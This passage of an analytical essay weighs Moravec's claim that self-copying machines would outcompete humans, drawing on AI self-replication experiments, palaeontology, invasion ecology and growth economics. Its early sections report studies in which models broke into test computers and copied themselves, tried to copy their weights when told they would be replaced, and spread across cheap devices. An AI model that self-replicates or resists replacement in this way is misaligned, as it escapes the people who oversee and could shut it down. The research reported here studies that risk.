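Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the whole sequence, but gave the AI system direct access to the second computer. Air and colleagues reported that a model with 32 billion parameters (weights) succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts. An earlier paper from Fudan University reported success rates of 50 and 90 per cent for two larger models, though the critique *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* found gaps in its statistics.

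In May 2026 Air and colleagues at Palisade Research reported that a model with 27 billion parameters broke into a deliberately insecure test computer and set up a working copy of itself in 33 per cent of the attempts in which it did not refuse. They also reported that such copies could repeat the process.

In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares many of these test environments to "soft jelly" and expects less alarming results in a company network with even moderate monitoring.

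An AI system that can copy itself when told to might never try to do so otherwise. Air and colleagues therefore separate capability from propensity, and cite two studies of propensity. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told that they would be replaced. A different Zhang, with colleagues (2025), gave models control of a computer cluster and put them under operational pressure, and more than half tried to copy themselves. These results make a purely accidental start more plausible, although a person could also instruct a model to spread.

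Two leading companies have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules, even as AI systems have become better at it. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, but had removed it by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays releases.

### Anthropic's warning of October 2026

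Anthropic issued a public warning about self-copying on 12 October 2026. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, wrote that small models might be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. No one could switch off such a program from a central point, but the number of copies would take days to double.

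One experiment tested whether cheap devices could run a useful model. The researchers divided a model with 26 billion parameters among 15 TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory. It worked, but *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports a speed of 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second. At that rate, writing a 1,000-token plan takes about 43 minutes.

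In another experiment, described by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, an AI program started on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. It had to set up a working model on each of the others. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models managed individual steps but could not complete the sequence. The warning is about models smaller than GLM-5.2, and Zhou and Freeman estimated from past progress that small models would match it by the end of 2026.

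Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers' software had launched the AI programs, the instructions told them to spread, and the target computers required no login. Zhou and Freeman partly agree. According to Saxton, they call the success rate an upper bound and write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Five trials are also too few to measure the success rate precisely. A model that succeeds in four of them could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere between about 30 and 99 per cent under the same conditions. The experiments are good evidence that the separate abilities exist, but weaker evidence for the date.

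### What a copied program still lacks

Before copied programs could form an evolving population, they would need lasting access to computers, inherited differences and many generations.

The program could easily lose access to the computers because they belong to other people. If one copy of a model needs 15 TV boxes, a million boxes could run at most about 67,000 copies. If each box has a 1 per cent chance of being unplugged on any given day, the chance that all 15 stay connected is 0.99 to the power of 15, or 86 per cent. Each day, about one copy in seven would lose at least one box. The program would need spare boxes or a way to replace lost ones.

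Growth depends on how quickly owners remove the copies. If the number of copies doubles every three days, it grows by 26 per cent a day, and it would shrink only if owners together removed more than about 21 per cent of the copies each day. Owners who rarely check their devices would struggle to do this, but they would have far more time to respond than if the number doubled every hour.

AI systems that copy themselves pass on few differences, because computers copy files almost perfectly and the offspring normally has the same weights as its parent. Zhou and Freeman mention that a program could also download its weights again from a public site. The copy would then start from the original published model, so it would not inherit any changes the parent had made to its own weights.

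Anthropic's researchers found another way for copies to inherit information. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as high as 84 per cent in later ones. As with robots that pass on what they have learned, selection occurs only if some lines leave more copies because their notes are better.

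A trait with a 10 per cent advantage needs 96 generations to take over, which would take more than nine months at three days per generation. A large advantage would spread much faster, as it did for the variant that evaded the daily sweep, and a program that rewrote itself like the Darwin Gödel Machine could make many changes in one generation. But rewriting takes a lot of computing power. A single SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks and made heavy use of commercial language models, which would be hard to match at 0.39 tokens per second.

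### The precedent of computer worms

Worms, programs that spread from computer to computer without human help, have existed for decades. In November 1988 a graduate student at Cornell University released the Morris worm, which reached thousands of computers and overloaded many of them. The Slammer worm of 2003 was a few hundred bytes long and spread around the world within minutes. Neither worm had any intelligence, so software can multiply quickly and do damage without it.

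The history of worms also gives some reason for calm. Like the viruses in Boudry's comparison, worms have depended on programmers to improve them, and defenders could stop a worm by fixing the flaw it relied on.

An AI system would differ from a worm in ways that partly offset each other. At four bits per parameter, a model with 26 billion parameters takes up 13 gigabytes, tens of millions of times as much as the Slammer worm. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. The copy also needs a computer with enough memory and processing power to run it, whereas almost any vulnerable computer could run a worm.

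However, an ordinary worm fails on a device its programmer did not foresee. In Anthropic's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters worked out how to get a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. A repair that stops every copy of a worm might therefore stop an AI system only until it found another way to spread, so the past success of repairs against worms may not predict how well they would work against AI systems.

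Anthropic recommends making devices harder to infect but also preparing for a world where self-copying programs "are here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). These programs would not need to adapt much to persist. Some old computer worms have survived for years on machines that nobody updates, without evolving.

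## What ecology shows about superior competitors

Even machines that had evolved to take resources would displace people only if both needed the same resources and the machines outcompeted people for them, as assumption 5 says. Moravec cited the fate of South America's marsupials as evidence that species almost never survive superior competitors. In the passage that Joy reprinted, he wrote that northern placental mammals, with slightly better metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems, eliminated almost all the marsupials in "only a few thousand years" after the Isthmus of Panama rose. Palaeontologists now give a very different account of those mammals.

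### The meeting of the American mammals

The Great American Biotic Interchange took millions of years. Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, collected 325 records of animals and plants that crossed between North and South America. The crossings began sporadically 23 million years ago, became continuous about 15 million years ago and were most frequent in the last three to five million years. The land bridge was complete roughly three million years ago. Mammals then crossed in several waves, which *Dispersal of Pleistocene Equus (Family Equidae) into South America* dates to between 2.6 million and 125,000 years ago.

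Some of the southern natives lived alongside the newcomers for most of that time. Buckley (2015) notes in *Ancient collagen reveals evolutionary history of the endemic South American 'ungulates'* that two groups of native hoofed mammals survived until around the end of the last ice age. They included *Toxodon*, a heavy animal somewhat like a rhinoceros, and *Macrauchenia*, which looked like a camel. Both died out about 12,000 years ago, well over two million years after the bridge formed.

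Neither was a marsupial. According to *Evolutionary Models for the Diversification of Placental Mammals Across the KPg Boundary*, proteins from their fossils show that their closest living relatives are horses, rhinoceroses and tapirs. Sloths, armadillos and anteaters are also placentals, as are the monkeys and guinea pig relatives that reached South America tens of millions of years before the land bridge. Moravec's pouched deer never existed, and competition between placentals and marsupials could explain only a small part of what happened.

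His pouched tigers had a counterpart in the sparassodonts, close relatives of the marsupials that hunted in South America for some 60 million years. One of them, *Thylacosmilus*, had sabre teeth and weighed about 120 kilograms. In *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)*, Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022) analysed the fossils of 66 species and found that, from about 17 million years ago, sparassodont species died out faster than new ones appeared. The first placental carnivores, relatives of the raccoon that ate plants as well as meat, arrived ten million years later, and the sparassodonts' extinction rate did not rise when they came. Dogs, cats and weasels arrived only after the sparassodonts were extinct.

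Tarquini and colleagues suspect a combination of dwindling prey, a cooling climate and the rise of the Andes, which made much of the continent drier. Their evidence is correlations in a patchy fossil record, so the mix of causes remains uncertain. The case against competition from dogs and cats is much stronger, because they had not yet arrived.

Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition in the extinction*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing the climates in which *Thylacosmilus* and two sabre-toothed cats lived. The overlap was 0.34 with one cat and 0.10 with the other, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The first cat has no known fossils in Argentina, where *Thylacosmilus* lived, so the two probably never met. But the comparison uses only 28 fossil finds and adds little to the evidence from the dates.

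### Why the north came out ahead

Northern mammals still did better overall. About 45 per cent of the mammal genera (groups of closely related species) now living in South America descend from northern immigrants, while only 10 per cent of those in North America, excluding Central America, descend from southern ones. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry*, used almost 20,000 fossil records to find out why.

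Northern and southern genera crossed at about the same rate, and the northern immigrants were not significantly better at diversifying after they arrived. The difference was that southern natives died out faster. During the Pliocene, from 5.3 to 2.6 million years ago, the extinction rate per genus per million years was 0.32 for southern natives and 0.18 for northern ones. At those rates, 27 per cent of southern genera and 16 per cent of northern genera would disappear in a million years. The number of native genera fell by 52 per cent in the south and 25 per cent in the north, so fewer southern genera were left to migrate north.

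Much of this loss came too early to fit Moravec's explanation. Genera crossed about twenty times as often in the following period, the Pleistocene, so most northern genera arrived after the southern fauna had shrunk. In the Argentine Pampas, 37 per cent of genera disappeared about 3.3 million years ago, just after a meteorite struck and as the climate became cooler and drier.

Carrillo and colleagues do not rule out that northern immigrants contributed. For the native hoofed mammals, however, they consider predation more plausible than competition, because these animals had not evolved alongside placental carnivores and may have been easy prey. The figure of 52 per cent is also uncertain, because about half of the sampled southern genera from just before the decline come from a single rock formation in Argentina, and the tropics have yielded few fossils. Carrillo called the story of less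 competitive southern mammals "oversimplified" in an interview with Azar (2020), and in *The puzzling history of South American mammals* he describes why they disappeared as an open question.

Many southern animals also succeeded in the north. During the Pleistocene, North America had nine genera of southern sloths and anteaters and five of armadillos and their relatives. Porcupines and armadillos still live there, as does the opossum, a marsupial that has spread as far as Canada. *Two major ecological shifts shaped 60 million years of ungulate faunal evolution* reports that large plant-eaters in the Americas came to fill a more varied and even range of ecological roles after the bridge formed. We would expect this if many newcomers lived somewhat differently from the natives.

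### When a competitor drives another to extinction

Moravec's example is poor, but the general claim could still be right. Ecologists do have a principle of competitive exclusion, which holds that two species with identical needs cannot coexist indefinitely if those needs are for limited resources. The usual way to make it precise is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed independently in the 1920s:

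dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂)/K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁)/K₂

- N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of individuals of the two species.
- t is time, so dN₁/dt is the speed at which the number of species 1 changes.
- r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which each species grows when it is rare and has no competitor.
- K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, the numbers that the surroundings could support if each species lived alone.
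- α₁₂ is the effect of one individual of species 2 on species 1, measured against the effect of one more individual of species 1. If it is 0.5, two newcomers use up as much of what species 1 needs as one of its own members does. α₂₁ is the effect in the other direction.

Suppose both carrying capacities are 100, α₁₂ is 1.2 and α₂₁ is 0.8. When species 2 is at 100 and species 1 is almost gone, the bracket for species 1 is about 100 − 120 = −20, so species 1 keeps declining. When species 1 is at 100 and a few of species 2 arrive, the bracket for species 2 is about 100 − 80 = 20, so species 2 multiplies. Species 2 can therefore always invade, and species 1 dies out because it cannot recover.

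If both effects are 0.6, each species can grow when it is rare and the other is common. Both populations settle at 62.5, where N + 0.6N = 100. Their total is 125, more than the 100 that either could reach alone, because each uses some resources that the other leaves.

A species can also survive a clearly superior competitor. If α₁₂ is 0.9 and α₂₁ is 0.3, each individual of species 2 does three times as much harm as it suffers. Species 1 still persists at about 14 individuals, alongside 96 of species 2. Its survival is not very comforting, though, because it has lost 86 per cent of its numbers.

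If the two species have identical needs, however, the slightest advantage is enough for one to replace the other. Both effects are then 1, so the species could coexist only if N₁ + N₂ equalled both K₁ and K₂. If K₁ is 100 and K₂ is 101, this is impossible, and species 2 takes over. Moravec's "slightly more effective" newcomers would win in that case, much as programs of 79 instructions eliminated those of 93 in Tierra. He left out how far the needs of the two sides overlap.

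In general, species 1 survives if α₁₂K₂ is less than K₁. Overlap determines α₁₂, but K₂, the number of competitors the environment can support, matters just as much. A competitor that takes only a hundredth of what each member of species 1 needs can still drive species 1 to extinction if the environment can support more than a hundred times as many competitors.

Growth rates don't appear in this condition. In all the cases above, a species that multiplies ten times faster reaches the same outcome sooner, so how fast robots could copy themselves would not by itself decide who survives. Exclusion can also be very slow. In the first case, if species 1 can grow by 2 per cent a year when alone, it shrinks by only 0.4 per cent a year once species 2 has reached its full population, and takes about 170 years to halve.

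### What introduced species do

People have carried thousands of species to places where they did not evolve, so biologists have many recent examples of native species meeting newcomers. *A scoping literature review on the impacts of non-native species* reports at least 37,000 established non-native species, of which more than 3,500 are invasive, meaning that they spread and harm native life. Roughly nine in ten established non-native species are therefore not classed as invasive, although nobody has studied all of them closely.

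When newcomers do cause extinctions, competition is seldom the way they do it. Szabo, Khwaja and colleagues (2012), in *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions*, compiled the 279 bird species and subspecies that had died out, or very probably had, since 1500. Introduced species played a part in 152 of these losses. They did so in the following ways, sometimes more than one for the same bird:

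| How introduced species harmed the birds | Species and subspecies lost |
|---|---|
| Predation | 117 |
| Damage to habitat | 31 |
| Disease | 29 |
| Competition | 6 |

*Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* similarly concludes that, among animals and plants in general, introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to drive native species to extinction.

These figures probably understate competition somewhat. It is harder to detect than a rat eating eggs, because a bird that gets a little less food each year may decline too slowly for anyone to notice the cause. Five centuries may also be too short for a competitor to drive a species extinct. Peh and Bird (2026), in *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction*, note that biologists still disagree about how important introduced species are as a cause of extinction worldwide. But competition would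 have to cause many times more extinctions than the records show for "almost never survive" to be a fair summary.

Introduced species can do great damage without eating native species or competing with them for food. *Harms of introduced large herbivores outweigh benefits to native biodiversity* examined introduced animals such as goats and wild boar. Of 679 cases of strong harm on islands, 670 involved something other than predation. Most of these harms fell short of extinction, but they are a better comparison for machines than the harms done by predators such as rats and cats, because machines would not eat people.

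Extinctions have also been concentrated on islands. Of the extinct birds compiled by Szabo and colleagues, 198 lived on oceanic islands, 35 on islands close to a continent and 46 on continents, including Australia. Island species often have small populations, no experience of mammalian predators and nowhere to flee. On a continent, a native species is more likely to find a region where the newcomer does badly.

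People resemble continental species in some ways and island species in others. They number billions, live in almost every climate and can change their habits within a generation, so a local defeat would not make them extinct. But they have never met a superior competitor, and if machines spread over the whole Earth, people would have nowhere to retreat to.

### Humans as the superior competitor

The best biological evidence for Moravec's claim comes from our own species, which he mentions only in passing. Until about 12,000 years ago, South America had some 25 species of plant-eating mammals weighing more than a tonne, including giant ground sloths and *Toxodon*, all of them now extinct. *Toxodon* coexisted with northern grazers and predators for over two million years, but disappeared within a few thousand years of people spreading through the continent.

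Researchers disagree about whether people caused the extinctions. According to *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models*, the evidence from South America does not yet show whether hunting killed off the large mammals, whether they were already declining as the ice age ended, or whether people killed off populations that the changing climate had already reduced. The timing fits all three explanations. One argument against climate as the only cause is that these animals had survived several earlier shifts between ice ages and warm periods.

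Hunters would not have needed to kill many animals at a time. Elephants and other very large mammals breed slowly, so a small number of extra deaths can turn slow growth into slow decline. A population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year falls from 100,000 to 100 in about 690 years, too gradually for any one generation of hunters to see much change. Hunters could also live on other food when a species became rare, so they would not have starved and given it time to recover.

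Islands provide clearer evidence, because people reached them at different times. Szabo and colleagues cite an estimate that about 2,000 bird species, mostly rails, disappeared from Pacific islands, the great majority before 1500 and after Polynesians settled there. Later extinctions often followed within a century of colonisation by technologically advanced settlers. A change in the world's climate is very unlikely to have coincided with each settlement. Hunting and introduced rats, dogs and pigs can explain the extinctions.

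Farming is much closer than hunting to what Moravec had in mind, because hunting is predation and his robots do not hunt people. On continents, clearing habitat for agriculture has been the most important cause of bird extinctions, and the University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* names habitat destruction as the most important current threat to species in general. According to *What new extinction data reveal about the state of life on Earth* (2025), three-quarters of the recorded extinctions on continents in the past 500 years occurred in fresh water. A farmer who drains a marsh to grow wheat has nothing against the frogs and doesn't want their food, but the frogs die because the farmer can put the land to another use and they cannot stop it.

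That is a precedent for one species displacing others "incidentally", in Moravec's word. It also shows that the displacement need not be complete. Many species live well in cities and fields, and people deliberately protect some of the others. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) reports that removing invasive species and restoring habitats can be highly effective, though the successes are uneven and far smaller than the losses. Species that depend on such protection survive because some people care about them. This part of the comparison is reassuring only if machines would similarly care about people, or answer to them.

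### From animals to machines

Robots might compete with people for farmland even though they don't eat. Suppose a person needs 2,000 square metres of farmland, and each robot takes 20 square metres of it for solar cells and its share of the factories. Adding one robot then has 0.01 times the effect on people of adding one more person. If all the farmland could feed ten billion people, 100 billion robots would take a tenth of it, and a trillion would take all of it.

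A trillion robots weighing 100 kilograms each would total 100 billion tonnes, about fifty times the world's present yearly output of steel. Metals might limit their numbers long before farmland ran out, unless the robots greatly expanded mining. A metal shortage would also affect people, since farms depend on tractors, pumps and trucks. Even very large numbers of robots would have almost no effect on food supplies if they put their solar cells in deserts instead of on farmland.

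The equations leave out several important things. They keep carrying capacities fixed, but machines that improved their own designs could learn to use poorer ores or hotter deserts and so repeatedly raise their own limit. Machines could also raise the limit for people, as tractors and fertiliser factories have done. The coefficient for competition from machines would then be negative, meaning that more machines would allow more people. Unlike frogs in a marsh, people also own land, trade and make laws, so whether they kept the resources they need would depend partly on prices and politics.

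Robots could still harm people by damaging the environment, even if the two had different needs. Two animals that graze the same meadow both suffer if it turns to dust. Robots that did not breathe, drink or eat would compete less with people for air, water and crops, but they would also have no need of their own to keep the air breathable, the rivers clean or the soil fertile. A mine that poisoned a river would not harm them unless people could penalize them for it. The damage that goats and farmers do to habitats is therefore a better guide to this danger than the meeting of the American mammals.

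## Whether robots could price humans out of resources

People can pay to keep land for their own use, but Moravec expected robot industries to outbid them. His accounts of prices seem to conflict. In the passage that Joy reprinted, prices rise beyond what people can afford. In his 1993 essay, he expected the prices of food and manufactured goods to "plummet" because robots would make them so cheaply. People would go without because they had lost their wages, and in the "ridiculous extreme" robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody had the money to buy.

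Machines could make furniture cheaper and land more expensive at the same time. Whether people survive depends on how their incomes compare with the price of what they need.

### When a price rise becomes fatal

A person can afford to live if

wages + income from property + transfers ≥ cost of subsistence.

Transfers are payments such as pensions and benefits, and subsistence is the least food, energy, land and materials that a person needs. Suppose someone receives 20,000 a year and subsistence costs 4,000. If the cost of subsistence rises to 20,000, it takes the whole income. If it rises further and the income stays fixed, the person can no longer buy enough to survive.

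Owning property can let a person survive larger price rises. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 is land rent that rises in step with the price of subsistence. The person can then survive a ninefold rise, since 18,000 + 9 × 2,000 equals 9 × 4,000. If the rent starts at 4,000 or more, no price rise is fatal. A farmer who lives off her own land is similarly protected. A pension protects equally well if it rises with the price of subsistence and the government keeps paying it.

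Robots would also raise only some of the prices. If land, energy and raw materials account for 1,200 of the 4,000, and processing, transport and building for the rest, the price of those resources would have to rise more than fourteenfold to use up an income of 20,000. An income of 5,000 would be used up before the price doubled. Poor people without land would reach the limit long before the average person did.

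People have already priced other people out of resources. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 blog post reissued in 2026, describes a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. Historians think growing cash crops for richer customers far away made it worse.

### Wages when machines can do every job

Most people live mainly on wages, so a great deal depends on what human work would be worth. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, used a standard equation for the output of an economy:

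Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1.

- Y is total output.
- A is the level of technology.
- L is labour, which here includes machines that can do any human job.
- K is capital, such as factories and roads.
- W is land, or anything else that investment cannot increase.
- The exponents a, b and c are positive and give the share of output that goes to labour, capital and land.

In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is aY/L. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of n while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by n⁻ᶜ. If c is 0.1 and labour and capital grow a hundredfold, the wage falls by 37 per cent, and A must rise by 58 per cent to restore it.

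Barnett thinks technology could well keep ahead for many years, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, but he doubts it could do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. His guesses, which do not come from the equation, put the chance that wages fall below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

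The same equation gives a rent of cY/W per unit of land, so one worker's wage can rent (a/c) × (W/L) units, whatever the level of technology. If labour grows a hundredfold, a wage rents a hundredth as much land as before. A worker who could once rent fifty times the land needed to feed one person can then rent only half of what is needed. Better technology helps that worker only if it produces more food per hectare or makes food without farmland. In the earlier example, with A unchanged, rents rise 63-fold, so a smallholder becomes rich even as landless workers starve.

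The model treats all land as the same, so it overstates the competition for farmland if machines can use deserts. But it shows why cheap goods and fast growth are not enough to protect people who live on wages alone.

Barnett also points out that machines would remove a grim limit on how far wages can fall. In an all-human economy, wages below subsistence kill workers, and the resulting labour shortage pushes wages up again. If machines can replace the missing workers, wages can fall to the cost of running a machine. He adds that his argument is about wages, not welfare, because dividends, public payments or charity could still support people well.

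### Comparative advantage and the working horse

Many economists answer such worries with the principle of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of other things to do it than someone else would. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even people who are worse than a machine at everything.

In Noahpinion's example, a unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by conducting a medical appointment or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same appointment. Total value is still highest when the doctor takes the appointment and the computer does the engineering, because together they produce $2,200, while the computer alone would produce at most $2,000.

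The argument relies on a shortage of something that AI needs and people don't, most obviously computing power. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* predicts that computing power will stay scarce, partly because transistors are approaching the size of atoms. It estimates that about a 140-fold improvement remains, based on a present spacing of 48 nanometres and a minimum of 0.34. But that is a ratio of lengths, and if transistors shrank that much in both directions, nearly 20,000 times as many would fit on a chip. This limit may therefore be further away than Econlib suggests. Noahpinion adds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

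Energy gives no such protection, because people need it too. If more energy were all it took to make more AI, Noahpinion concedes, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings". The introduction to the reissued post says the real economic danger is AI taking too much land and energy, and calls for legal limits on data centres. The post thus accepts Moravec's mechanism, and its defence of human jobs depends partly on governments preventing it.

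Working horses are the usual example of what can go wrong. According to *Learning more from horse employment history*, new technology created work for horses for centuries. A horse could pull about fifty times as much in a canal boat as in a cart, and cheaper transport increased demand. Railways destroyed long-distance coaching but brought so many passengers and goods to the stations that the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. But the internal combustion engine could eventually do nearly everything a horse did, and the number of horses in the United States fell by 85 per cent between 1910 and 1960.

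Horses still had a comparative advantage when tractors replaced them. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse should plough. Its day's work frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. If hauling earns 20 cents per ton-mile, the horse is worth $2 a day, and a farmer who spends $3 a day on its upkeep will get rid of it. Comparative advantage determines which job the horse does, but not whether that job covers its upkeep. According to a passage quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but it was "so low that it did not pay for their feed".

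Horses were displaced while their feed was getting cheaper, with the price of hay halving between 1910 and 1930. Readers who discussed the horse essay suspected that other costs of keeping a horse mattered more, such as shelter and the farmer's time, and Noahpinion points to the price of urban land for stables. Moravec similarly expected cheap goods and expensive space to exist together.

The comparison with horses is weakest on property, because horses owned nothing. They also could not vote, and their owners decided how many foals to breed. *What about the horses*, written by someone who expects human labour to keep some value, notes that critics agree but contend that it may be worth less than the cost of living. People could survive that if they had other income. Horses had only the "wage" of their keep, although many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor because they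 were fond of them.

### How fast robots could build an economy

Resources would become scarce sooner if robots multiplied quickly. Von Neumann, who also designed a self-reproducing machine, worked out how to calculate the fastest possible growth of an economy that makes all its own inputs. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, applied this method to US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Assuming that AI and robots replace all workers and that every industry otherwise keeps its existing methods, he found that physical output could double about once a year.

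A more technical account, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, bases its calculations on a robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour. Such a robot would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Matching a human brain takes 10^15 calculations per second, an estimate with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. With these figures, output doubles in about 15 months if factories keep their present hours and in under 11 months if they run day and night. Binder's article describes the effect of a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips as insignificant, but in the technical account it lengthens the 15 months to just over two years.

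Several things would slow this down. If people consumed half of all output, the doubling time would be 20 months. An economy four times the size of today's would largely exhaust the world's oil, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years. Today's economy also makes too few machine tools and too many consumer goods for such growth. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* calculates that, with realistic saving rates and construction times, the energy supply would take four or five years to double, and about half as long to double again.

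In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought similarly estimated that once AI can do all mental work, robot factories using present physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. Before that, they expected AI to direct human workers, raising physical output perhaps tenfold within a few years. Much later, molecule-sized machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, but this is far more speculative because it rests on analogies with living things and on extrapolating past cost reductions.

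All these estimates start with machines that can do every job, including those in mines and chip factories, so they assume most of the closure that no group of robots has come near. Readers of the technical account argued over whether chip production would delay everything else, since chip plants take years to build. The reply was that chips are a small share of the capital required. Even so, they could cause a long delay. The estimates are best read as describing what production could achieve after full automation, not when full automation will happen.

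They also don't test whether people could afford to live. The second part assumes that human consumption stays at its present level, as if a planner had set that share aside. In a market, investors would have to bid for machinery and construction workers, and Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. This is Moravec's mechanism, although Binder thinks that the boom might also draw more people into factory jobs and that goods would later become extremely cheap.

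### Owners who spend and owners who reinvest

One reader of the technical account asked who would want so much output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Another answered that the owners of the machines might use the output in an arms race or to remake the world according to an ideology or religion, neither of which has a natural limit. Binder likewise expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output so that rivals don't overtake them.

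In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described where such competition might lead. He imagined a future in which minds can be copied and altered. Some minds spend resources on things they value, such as art, play and friendship, while others put everything into work and making more of their own kind. Human pleasures presumably helped our ancestors to reproduce, but they may not remain useful. If they don't, the minds that give them up will gradually take over. The result could be a complex and very productive civilisation in which nobody enjoys anything.

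Binder's growth rates show how quickly this could happen. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and doubles its wealth every year, while the other consumes half its output and doubles its wealth every 20 months. After ten years, the first group is 1,024 times as rich as it was and the second 64 times, so the second owns about 6 per cent of the total. The second group could buy far more than before of anything machines can make, but it would have to bid for land against a group with sixteen times its wealth. It would be safe only if it already owned the land it needed and refused to sell.

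Bostrom proposed changing what competition rewards. A world authority could tax or restrict the pure competitors, limit their reproduction and reserve resources for those who live for other things. He called such an authority a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which might be anything from a democratic world government to a machine. It would have to be in place before the competitors became too powerful to control. An authority that strong could do enormous harm, and a protected share of land or income might serve much of the same purpose with less power. But separate countries would find even that hard to maintain if each feared falling behind the others.

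### Electricity, water and land

AI already competes with households for electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. It projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, a little under 3 per cent, which means growth of almost 15 per cent a year. If growth continued at that rate, by about 2055 data centres would use as much electricity as the whole world did in 2024.

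The effect on household bills varies greatly from place to place. The most striking case is PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern American states and Washington, D.C. It holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available. In 2025 its independent market monitor estimated that present and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of one auction, covering a year. That is about $140 for each of the region's roughly 67 million people, though businesses pay part of it. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that prices had tended to fall, after inflation, in the American states where electricity use had grown fastest since 2019. New customers there helped to pay for power lines that the grid needed anyway.

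An extra $140 is hard on a poor household but far less than a fivefold rise in the cost of subsistence. Prices jumped in the PJM auction because demand grew faster than companies could build and connect power plants. That kind of shortage can ease within years, unlike a shortage of land.

Data centres still use far less water and land than farming. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, less than a thousandth of what irrigation consumes there. Even a small national share can cause trouble in a dry district. Noahpinion mentions the Colorado River, where farming businesses take most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. A solar farm in a sunny region produces around 100 gigawatt-hours a year per square kilometre, so supplying all the data centres projected for 2030 would take some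 9,500 square kilometres of panels, about 0.02 per cent of the world's agricultural land.

None of this yet involves machines competing for themselves. A technology company buys electricity because it hopes people will pay for what its computers do. The profits go to shareholders, who are people or institutions holding shares for people, and the company stops buying if customers lose interest. Using more power gives a model more copies only when people choose to run more of it. Machines would be competing for themselves if they kept what they earned and decided to spend it on more machines. Noahpinion raises the concern that AI might come to own its means of production, and says its optimistic argument assumes humans own the AI.

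A household pays the same higher price whether it is bidding against a company or an independent machine. But the harm is easier to remedy if the bidder is a company, because a government can tax it and its shareholders can spend their dividends on food.

### Sunlight and the move into space

Sunlight is the largest source of energy on Earth. About 174,000 terawatts reach the top of the atmosphere, roughly 8,700 times the 20 terawatts or so that humanity uses from all sources. At first sight, this appears to be enough for both humans and robots.

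Steady doubling would quickly change that. Solar panels that turned 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity and covered all the land on Earth, including farms and cities, would supply roughly 280 times present energy use. Energy use would reach that level after just over eight doublings, which would take less than a decade at one doubling a year and about 16 years at one every two years. In practice, rising land prices, politics or shortages of other materials would slow growth long before then. But if robots did multiply that fast, abundant sunlight could delay serious competition for land by only a few doublings.

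Space offers far more room. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as Earth intercepts. Moravec observed that empty, sunlit space suits machines well but is deadly to living things, though he thought the Moon might be off limits to businesses that would alter its appearance. Barnett considers a later time when land is scarce even across the whole solar system, because machines can turn the material of any farm into computers.

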